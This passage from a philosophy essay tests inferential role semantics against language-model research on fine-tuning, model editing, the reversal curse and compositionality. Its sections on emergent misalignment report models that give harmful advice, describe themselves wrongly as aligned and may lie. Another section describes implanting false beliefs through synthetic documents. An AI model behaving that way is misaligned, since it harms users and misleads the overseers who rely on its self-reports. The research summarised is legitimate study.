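| glass | Hemingway | chandeliers, prisms, brocade | saucer, waiter, table | 0 of 9 |
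| can | Encyclopedia | could, must, will | could, must, will | 10 of 10 |
| atomism | Encyclopedia | hermeneutics, marxian, literalism | hermeneutics, literalism, dialectical | 7 of 10 |

The similarity between "know" and "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. The other similarities on the list for "know" changed even less, and all nine words stayed in the same order. For "can", only the ninth and tenth words changed places. How often the texts use a word explains much of this. Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway only three times. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. "Atomism" occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, but it still kept most of its neighbours. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that even a rare word becomes hard to move once the words around it have settled.

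They conclude that meaning in such models is stable enough for communication, and that the remaining instability is useful because it reveals real changes in use. But the figures 0.95231 and 0.95284 describe a relation between two words, so strictly speaking "know" has changed differentially too. "Know" counts as stable only if we ignore the exact similarities and look at the order of its closest words, much as "Moon" kept its role only when we ignored exact probabilities. Mary Hesse, the philosopher whose network theory of meaning they defend, accepted that using a word in a new situation shifts the meaning of every other word, "however little".

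Grindrod and colleagues, like Pollock, suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. For example, someone says he likes peas, and his host serves him marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. The two had always meant slightly different things by "peas", but the difference had never mattered before.

These experiments are only a rough guide to what happens when engineers fine-tune a language model. Grindrod and colleagues trained each model from scratch instead of training an existing one further. Word2vec starts from random weights, so two runs on the same text would also differ, and some of the change in "atomism" may be due to chance. They matched neighbours by spelling, so they couldn't tell whether the neighbours themselves had changed. Lists of neighbours also reveal little about inference. "Must" is the second closest word to "can" in both Word2vec models, but "You can leave" doesn't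 imply "You must leave".

### New neurons and weights, old behaviour

Large absolute changes can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code, at 35 checkpoints from its original training. For each of 169 elements of Python, such as the word "for" that begins a loop, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly. These sets were still changing after two trillion tokens of training.

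For 16 of the elements, the grammar requires a particular next token, so Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted it. These predictions mostly stopped improving within the first 4% of training. At the end of training, switching off an element's current neurons typically cut the probability of the right token by about a third more than switching off random neurons did. Switching off the neurons that had responded most at the 4% point had an effect that was not reliably different from switching off random ones. A theory that tied the meaning of "for" to particular neurons would imply that the word's meaning kept changing while the model kept using it the same way. Inferential role semantics avoids this implication, because a word's role doesn't depend on which neurons produce it.

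The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how many meanings have changed. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning had left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15%. But the weights that reinforcement learning changed were in nearly all parts of the network, so almost any answer could depend on some of them. Reinforcement learning could therefore change many meanings while leaving most weights as they were.

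Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, however small the weight was. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, took the size of each weight into account and found that reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in a set of mostly newer models. Larger training steps made most of this apparent stability disappear. Many weights appear unchanged partly because computers store them with limited precision. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. For example, a weight of 0.5 stays at 0.5 unless training moves it by about 0.002.

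### What a model forgets

Changes in a model's output probabilities are closer to changes in its inferential roles. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that these changes also predict how much a model forgets, whereas the size and number of weight changes do not predict it consistently. They measured the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a model gives each possible output x the probability P(x) before training and Q(x) afterwards, the divergence is

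Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.98 to 0.97 and "no" is the only alternative, the divergence is about 0.002. If it falls to 0.60, the divergence is about 0.42. Any change in the probabilities makes the divergence greater than zero, but small changes increase it very little.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on the new task, such as answering chemistry questions, but it predicted how much the models' scores fell on unrelated tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. After reinforcement learning, however, scores on the old tests hardly fell, although a holist would expect training on chemistry to affect other subjects. A model can therefore learn a new task and keep most of its old answers.

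Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated which old answers are at risk. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 new facts and 8,000 it had already learned. Its accuracy on other facts it had already learned fell from 93% to 78%. There was no such fall when they left out the new facts.

They then taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some of the places had realistic names like "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million realistic names, accuracy on known facts dropped by 39 percentage points, but after a million codes it dropped by no more than 4. Kaplan and colleagues also made two kinds of name in between by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. The more similar the vectors for a kind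 of name were to those for real cities, the more the model forgot:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy after 10,000 facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is the kind of side effect one would expect from shared weights, since training on one item affects similar items most.

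Kaplan and colleagues also measured absolute change by comparing each known name's vector with its vector before training. One minus the cosine similarity rose to about 0.05 in every condition while the model was learning the question format. With codes it stayed there and the model forgot very little, so some absolute change is harmless. With realistic names it kept rising to about 0.11.

One of the cities the model got wrong was Milan, which it might now place in Greece. If so, it accepts a new inference from "Milan", and the word's role has changed even on a coarse view of roles. But most people would say that the model has a false belief about Milan. The obvious way to check whether the word still refers to Milan is to test which other claims containing "Milan" the model accepts. If it still accepts that Milan has a famous Gothic cathedral and a fashion week, then on Jackman's account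 the word still refers to Milan. If it now accepts about "Milan" everything it used to accept about "Thessaloniki", the word has probably changed its reference. Kaplan and colleagues tested isolated facts, so their results don't show which of these happened.

Penalising the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier checkpoint prevented most of the forgetting. The model then learned 93% of the new facts and still answered 91% of the old questions correctly. So a model can learn thousands of facts without losing many of its old answers, although this doesn't show that the new facts change all the inferences they should.

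### Looking for new concepts

If fine-tuning gave a model new concepts, it might also give it new features. To look for them, researchers use a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns a single list of features but gives each feature two directions, one for rebuilding the original model's activations and one for rebuilding those of the fine-tuned model. If the two directions have lengths b and c, one can score the feature by

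½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(b, c)).

A feature whose directions are equally long in both models scores 0.5 and counts as shared. If b, the length of its direction in the base model, is 0, the score is 1, and the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with the version Google fine-tuned as a chatbot. A standard crosscoder listed 3,176 features as existing only in the chatbot, but most were artefacts. The crosscoder's training penalises long directions, which can shrink a direction to zero even though the original model uses it. In other cases, the original model represented the same thing by a combination of other features. A crosscoder without this penalty listed fewer features as new, but more of them really were specific to the chatbot. They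 included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning on narrow subjects.

A feature for refusals seems to concern a chatbot's behavior rather than the meanings of its words. Shared features don't prove shared meanings either. The crosscoder assigns a shared feature the same strength in both models for any given text, but that feature could still lead to different inferences in each.

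Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar contrast with a simpler method. In each model, they calculated the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. They could meaningfully compare directions before and after the model's training as a chatbot because a fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the original. The true-false direction stayed much the same, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. This suggests that the training changed the model's disposition to refuse while preserving its distinction between true and false.

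### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. This spread from one subject to many others looks like what a holist would predict, but it depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the wide effects as still contested, and warns that misalignment scores can change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers.

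The word "harmful" may have changed its meaning, so that the model counts its bad advice as harmless, or it may mean what it always did and the model has become disposed to give harmful advice. One test is to ask the model to apply the word. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Before this training, the models rated their own misalignment close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards, the average rating was 0.62 for the models trained on trivia and 0.36 for those trained on code. Further training on correct answers and secure code lowered these averages to 0.14 and 0.23. If "harmful" and "harmless" had swapped meanings, the models should have called themselves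 harmless when their advice was at its worst. They instead rated themselves as more misaligned, which suggests that "harmful" kept its meaning.

The evidence from other models is more mixed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on bad examples from six fields, then asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% to 97% of the test questions.

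"Aligned" and "harmful" may have changed their meanings for these last three models, but another test by Weckauff and colleagues is evidence against this for the model trained on insecure code. They showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. It could hardly have been so selective without distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones, so it seems more likely to have described itself wrongly than to have lost the concept of harm.

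When asked to rate how harmful answers were, all the models rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. This might mean their standards had changed, but inaccurate ratings tend towards the middle of a scale anyway.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthened a pattern they already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small group of directions that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model without such training raised the share to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent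 Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned independently have similar directions for misalignment. An actor who switches from playing a doctor to playing a poisoner says very different things, but doesn't need to learn new meanings for her words. Similarly, a single disposition that affects many answers could explain the wide effects of fine-tuning without meaning holism.

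A misaligned model may also lie, which makes its inferential roles harder to measure. Suppose it answers "no" to "Are death cap mushrooms poisonous?" Taken at face value, this answer shows that it no longer accepts the inference from "death cap" to "poisonous". One could then ask it to explain the death in a detective story whose victim has death caps and wine for lunch. If it answers that the mushrooms killed him, it still makes the inference and has only stopped admitting it. If it attributes the death to the wine, and gives similar answers about first aid and botany, it has probably stopped making the inference. Even then, it may only have acquired a false belief about death caps. A change of meaning would be more plausible if it also denied that death caps are mushrooms with pale green caps that often grow near oak trees.

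## How far a new fact spreads through a model's inferences

Someone who learns that feeding seaweed to cows reduces their methane can conclude that a dairy farm that starts doing this will probably lower its emissions, and may also come to doubt a textbook that says diet makes no difference. Quine pictured our beliefs as a web in which a change in one place can require changes anywhere else. When a language model learns a new fact, its other inferences often change much less. Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on many subjects, but that doesn't mean the model has drawn the right conclusions from what it learned.

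### Facts that models can't turn round

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, whom the models couldn't have read about before. For 30 celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

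The table shows how often the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 then answered correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama 1 model with 7 billion weights failed in the same way.

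Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent, but only 33% of the time when given the parent's name and asked for the celebrity. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers couldn't check GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about private people.

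GPT-4 easily infers that B is A when the prompt contains the sentence "A is B". It fails only when it has to rely on a sentence from its training.

### Explanations and remedies

The usual explanation is that most language models learn to predict text from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on one direction alone gives the right answer to the reverse question exactly the same score as the wrong ones, which is very close to what Berglund and colleagues found.

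One remedy is to train models in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at reversing facts. Another method is to hide some of the words and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this on the fictitious celebrities. Google's Gemma 3 4B got almost none of the reversed questions right after ordinary training, but 45% after training with hidden words. BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, got 86% with hidden words. Both scores fell to 0% when the training never hid the name that the model later had to produce.

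So the models seem to learn each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found further signs of this in the activations. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. An inferential role theorist should worry that the model needed practice producing the name before it could answer the reverse question, though she needn't mind if a network stores one fact in two places.

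Wang and Sun (2025) suggest a deeper cause in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* The binding problem, from neuroscience, is how a network combines information from different places into a single representation of a thing. They think a transformer represents a person one way when it reads her name and another way when it is about to produce it, and fails to connect the two. They also think that training on one person disturbs what the model has stored about people with similar names. This side effect, like the one in the earlier example of features that share two units, depends on a dot product.

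To test this, Wang and Sun trained small transformers on artificial facts. When each person had one vector, used whether she came first or last in a fact, the models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. When people instead had two-token names that partly overlapped with other people's, the models got 0% right. Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts a person's representation instead of her name, and it could reverse many facts. Adding a memory that gives each name its own vector improved it further.

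However, they had to know in advance where in the network the representations of people would be, and the memory works only if each thing has exactly one name. It would presumably treat "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" as names for two different things, which would make it harder to learn that what is true of one is true of the other.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Engineers who want to change a single fact can edit a model's weights directly. A well-known method, ROME, treats one layer of the network as a memory. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", this layer receives a vector k that identifies the tower and returns a vector v with information about it. To move the tower, ROME looks for a new vector v* that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". It then changes the layer's weights so that k produces v*. In a simplified version, the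 layer's output for any input x changes by

(x · k) / (k · k) × (v* − v),

where the dots stand for dot products. Suppose k is (1, 0), and the two numbers in the output stand for Paris and Rome, so that v is (1, 0) and v* is (0, 1). For the tower itself the fraction is 1, and the output becomes (0, 1), as intended. But if the vector for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, and the Louvre's output changes from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6). The edit has then moved the Louvre to Rome as well. (The full method includes a correction that reduces such side effects.) Nothing in the calculation ensures that the model will now place the tower in Italy.

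Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a test called RippleEdits to find out whether the consequences of an edit follow. It has six parts, and five of them apply to the Eiffel Tower:

| What the test checks | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
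| Combining the edit with a fact about Rome | Which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |
| Combining it with a fact about something else | Which city is Le Jules Verne, the restaurant in the Eiffel Tower, in? | Rome |
| Other names | Which city is La Tour Eiffel in? | Rome |
| Facts that should stay the same | When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1889 |

The sixth part checks, for example, that a model that learns of a new brother doesn't forget the other siblings.

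Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other editing methods on four models, the largest of which had 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a model couldn't fail just because it lacked a background fact, such as that the city of Rome is in Italy. Average scores were still between 38% and 66%. The models did well when a question used another name for the same thing, but they often missed logical consequences of the edit, especially when it concerned a famous subject. With ROME, the model GPT-J got 54% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and less than 6% for famous ones.

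In a sample of failures after edits with ROME, the models repeated the old answer in only 20% to 27% of cases. In the rest, they gave evasive answers, such as "a mystery", or wrong or irrelevant ones. So an edit can affect related answers without making them right. Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. For Llama 7B, this raised the average score by 29 points compared with ROME.

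*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of inference. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), one edit makes the music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India, and another makes the town of Taloga the capital of India. The model should then say that the capital of Pearlman's country is Taloga. According to *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025), GPT-J with a newer editing method correctly answered 47% of two-step questions, 40% of three-step questions and 23% of four-step questions, better than with ROME or a related method.

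The drop for longer chains could occur even if edited facts weren't especially hard to reason with. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will correctly answer 49% of two-step questions, 34% of three-step questions and 24% of four-step questions. It is therefore better to also test the steps separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does for GPT-J.

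Edits may also spread by similarity more than by logic. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier work in which an edit was more likely to disturb facts with similar embeddings. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether the right consequences follow more often when training on the original fact and training on the consequence would change the weights in similar ways. Similarity would explain why an edit about the Eiffel Tower can affect facts about the Louvre but not facts about Italy. *ChainEdit* tries to fix this by using logical rules to spread edits.

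### What a rational model would change

It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. If we edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it could infer that someone moved the tower there or that Gustave Eiffel's company built it there. Old photographs of Paris would show the tower only if it had been moved. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues discuss many such difficulties in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). If we tell a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from some third country. The rational conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, which we may not know.

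Hase and colleagues also doubt that a rational agent would work out every consequence. People who make a surprising observation think about it for a while and then stop, and it would be irrational not to. It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs of its own to revise. It may be more like a database, which is not expected to keep its entries consistent, or it may imitate many authors, in which case an edit might change the apparent beliefs of only some of them.

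To get a clear standard, they created an artificial world with 100,000 facts and fixed statistical links between them, such as between where people studied and their jobs. They trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on sentences about this world and compared it with an ideal reasoner that updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. In one case, they changed the university that a woman called Grace Stone Coates had attended. The ideal reasoner concluded that she was probably a politician and not a Hollywood producer, but the transformer didn't. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question like this one, the transformer always learned the edited fact but answered the related question correctly only 1% of the time.

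After learning the sentence about where Coates studied, the model also failed to accept the same sentence with "is true" added at the end. This inference is much more basic than one from a person's university to their job, which one could argue has nothing to do with meaning. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

### The same facts in training and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting the facts in its prompt. When the facts about fictitious celebrities were in the prompt, the model got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although it only had to choose from four names and guessing would have given 25%. It did worse than chance because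 it always preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question was.

Fine-tuning worked better when the facts belonged to a larger system. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". The fine-tuned model could reverse some of the facts, though it still did better with the facts in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may not be able to reverse this directly, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can use that as evidence that eagles are birds. A holist could cite this result, because it suggests that a fact spreads further the more connections it has. But when the model had learned only which larger category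 a category belonged to, it had trouble inferring the rest even with the facts in its prompt.

They also found that the fine-tuned model answered much better when they had a model read the facts in a prompt and write down what followed from them, then added these conclusions to the training data. Its answers were sometimes even better than those it gave with the original facts in its prompt. Gemini could therefore draw many of the conclusions, but training on the facts alone didn't make it do so.

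### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got facts to spread much further. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took a false claim for granted, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the fine-tuned model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Its answers were usually consistent with the false temperature. Editing the weights directly with a newer method than ROME worked badly on all these tests.

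The model also kept most of its false beliefs when it was told that it had just been trained on something false, or when another model argued against them for four turns. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, hardly revised its false beliefs however long it reasoned. By contrast, a model given a false claim only in its prompt used the claim in its answers but often abandoned it when challenged.

Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less secure. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) adds that an implanted belief can pass behavioural tests like these without influencing later training in the expected way.

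These documents already stated some of the inferences the model could have drawn. Each false claim came with a detailed description of a world in which it was true, including reasons for it and some of its consequences. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model only on paraphrases of the description, the claim spread less. So it is hard to tell how much the model inferred about bakeries and how much it had read.

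### What poor spread means for inferential roles

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. The newest models tested include Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Stronger models may well do better, partly because larger training sets are more likely to contain a fact in both orders. A model that reasons in writing can also turn a backward question into several forward ones. For example, if asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it could list famous actors and recall each one's mother.

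A sceptic can argue from the failures that language models have hardly any real inferential roles. If a man said that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but had no idea whether Mary Lee Pfeiffer had any children, we would wonder whether he knew what "mother" means. This inference is a much better candidate for being valid by meaning alone than any inference about seaweed, so even someone who rejects holism should be concerned. But GPT-4 makes this kind of inference when the first fact is in its prompt, and the sceptic would have to explain why that isn't evidence of a real inferential role.

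A less sceptical reading is that models have inferential roles, but narrower ones than ours. This seems right for the names in the experiments. "Mother" occurs in many kinds of text, so a model can learn to use it in many kinds of inference. "Daphne Barrington" occurred only in 30 versions of one sentence, always at the beginning, so it isn't surprising that the model could do little else with it.

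People have similar limitations. Most of us find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, and a student who knows that "vache" means "cow" may be unable to think of the French word for "cow". People also miss consequences of what they know, so someone may know that Pluto no longer counts as a planet and still say that there are nine planets. But she will correct herself if we remind her of Pluto, and the student will probably recognise "vache" in a list. GPT-3 did no better than chance even when tested only on whether it favoured the right name over a random one. Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure that complete.

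The results also suggest that a model's weights store something like sentences, and that the model does most of its inference when those sentences are in the prompt or its written reasoning. To use invented numbers, suppose a model gives a 2% probability that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the parent of a film star, but 99% if the prompt says that she is Tom Cruise's mother. A Bayesian reasoner who learned that she is his mother would raise the probability from 2% to 99%. A model trained on that fact may stay at 2%, even though it still gives 99% when the fact is in the prompt. Its conditional probabilities would then be fine, but training wouldn't have updated its beliefs to match.

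This explains the reversal curse and the success of "Imagine that" better than the claim that models can't make the inferences at all. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini could reverse some facts after training on a larger system of them, and Llama seems to have applied its false belief about cakes to the budgets of bakeries.

If training on the fact about seaweed changes only the model's outputs about seaweed and methane, most inferential roles stay the same. That helps an inferential role theorist answer the instability objection, unless she is a strict holist, but it also makes it doubtful that the model has learned something about cows rather than a sentence containing the word "cow". An ideal reasoner's inferential roles would be less stable, because she would change her mind about farms, textbooks and perhaps climate policy, and each change would alter the roles of more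 words.

The theorist could avoid this by counting only inferences whose premises are all stated. From the premises that seaweed reduces methane and that a farm has started using it, it was reasonable to infer that the farm will lower its emissions even before anyone learned that the first premise is true. So "cow" would keep its role however far the new fact spread. But "Rover is a dog, so Rover is an animal" also has an unstated premise, that dogs are animals. To count this inference but exclude those with an unstated premise about seaweed, she has to say which premises can remain unstated, and for that she seems to need the analytic/synthetic distinction.

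## The argument that inferential roles do not compose

The instability objection compares two systems, or one system at two times. Fodor and Lepore have another objection, which applies even to a single speaker whose beliefs never change. Fodor and Lepore argue as follows:

1. Meanings are compositional.
2. Inferential roles are not compositional.
3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

A language is compositional if the meaning of every complex expression is a function of its syntax and the meanings of its parts. The conclusion follows from the premises, so an inferential role theorist has to reject one of them or show that "compositional" has a different meaning in each.

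### Why meanings should be compositional

Probably nobody has ever told you that a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn is on television, but you understand the sentence at once. The example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*. If English is compositional, you can understand the sentence just by knowing what its words mean and how English combines them. There is no limit to the number of such sentences, a feature of languages that philosophers call productivity, so nobody could learn their meanings one by one.

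Languages are also systematic, in that whoever can say "John loves Mary" can also say "Mary loves John". A tourist who has memorized "The soup is cold" and "The room is expensive" as strings of sounds can't say that the room is cold, whereas an English speaker can because she knows what each word contributes. Fodor and Lepore think productivity and systematicity would be baffling without compositionality, which they call "not negotiable" in *Brandom's Burdens* (2001). They make an exception for idioms such as "kick the bucket", which people have to learn separately.

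Pagin and Westerståhl point out in *Compositionality*, however, that most of the usual arguments show only that speakers can somehow compute the meanings of new sentences, which is a slightly weaker conclusion. In a language just like English except that an adjective means its opposite before a noun that begins with a vowel, "cheap car" would mean a cheap car, but "cheap automobile" would mean an expensive one. Since "car" and "automobile" have the same meaning, the meaning of the phrase wouldn't be a function of its syntax and the meanings of its parts. Yet the language would be as productive as English, and anyone who can spell could learn it, so productivity alone doesn't require compositionality. Compositional languages are simpler to use, though, which may be why nobody talks like this, and which makes compositionality a very plausible hypothesis about human languages.

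### Brown cows and pet fish

To support their second premise, Fodor and Lepore imagine someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous. She infers "It is dangerous" from "It is a brown cow", so this inference is part of the role that "brown cow" has for her. She also infers "It is an animal" from the "cow" part and "It is not green" from the "brown" part. But she doesn't think that cows or brown things in general are dangerous, so the inference to "dangerous" seems to come from her opinion of brown cows and not from the role of either word.

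The problem doesn't depend on eccentric beliefs like the one about cows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can usually infer from "It is a pet fish" that the animal weighs less than three ounces. We can't infer this from "It is a pet", since most dogs and cats weigh far more, or from "It is a fish", since it might be a tuna. Combining what follows from "pet" with what follows from "fish" doesn't give us the conclusion either. People make this inference because they know what sort of fish pet shops sell.

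### Two worlds

Fodor and Lepore think the problem remains if roles consist of probabilities, as on Field's account. They imagine a world where hardly any cows and hardly any brown things are dangerous, but almost all of the few brown cows are. The probability of danger is then low for cows, low for brown things and high for brown cows. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, replies that a function can turn two low probabilities into a high one. (Subtracting their sum from 1 would do it.)

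To rule out every such function, we need two cases in which the parts have the same probabilities but the phrase has different ones. Suppose two worlds each contain 1,000 cows, 10,000 brown things and 10 brown cows. In both worlds, nine cows and nine brown things are dangerous. In the first, these are the same nine animals, all brown cows. In the second, the two groups don't overlap, so no brown cow is dangerous.

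| Share that is dangerous | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Brown things | 9 of 10,000 (0.09%) | 9 of 10,000 (0.09%) |
| Brown cows | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

A function always gives the same output for the same inputs, so no function of 0.9% and 0.09% can yield 90% in one world and 0% in the other. It doesn't help to add the probability that a cow is brown, because that is 1% in both. (If the first world also has nine dangerous things that are neither brown nor cows, even the reverse inferences, from "dangerous" to "cow" and to "brown", have the same probabilities in both worlds.)

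Suppose that one language model has learned about the first world and another about the second. If a researcher asked both models only whether cows are dangerous and whether brown things are dangerous, she would get the same probabilities from each. She couldn't work out from these the probability that either model would assign to brown cows being dangerous.

But Block points out that on Field's account a role also includes the probability of a sentence given any other sentence. Given "This cow is brown", the first model assigns "This cow is dangerous" a probability of 90%, while the second assigns it 0%. So "cow" has a different full role in each model. The two worlds show that phrases can't get their roles from what follows from each word on its own, but they don't show that full roles fail to compose.

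### The retreat to analytic inferences

Another way to make roles compose is to count only analytic inferences. Suppose the meaning of "brown" consists of the inferences to "coloured" and "not green", and the meaning of "cow" consists of the inferences to "animal" and "not a horse". The meaning of "brown cow" can then consist of all four inferences. The inference to "dangerous" isn't one of them, so it isn't part of the phrase's meaning, whatever anyone believes about brown cows. The phrase therefore means the same in both worlds, as most people would expect.

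Fodor and Lepore agree that this would work, but it requires the analytic/synthetic distinction. They conclude that the following three claims are inconsistent:

- A word's meaning is its inferential role.
- Meanings are compositional.
- There is no principled analytic/synthetic distinction.

Fodor and Lepore think many philosophers accept compositionality, inferential role semantics, and Quine's rejection of the analytic/synthetic distinction. Anyone who keeps compositionality has to either accept the distinction or give up inferential role semantics, which probably means returning to some form of atomism.

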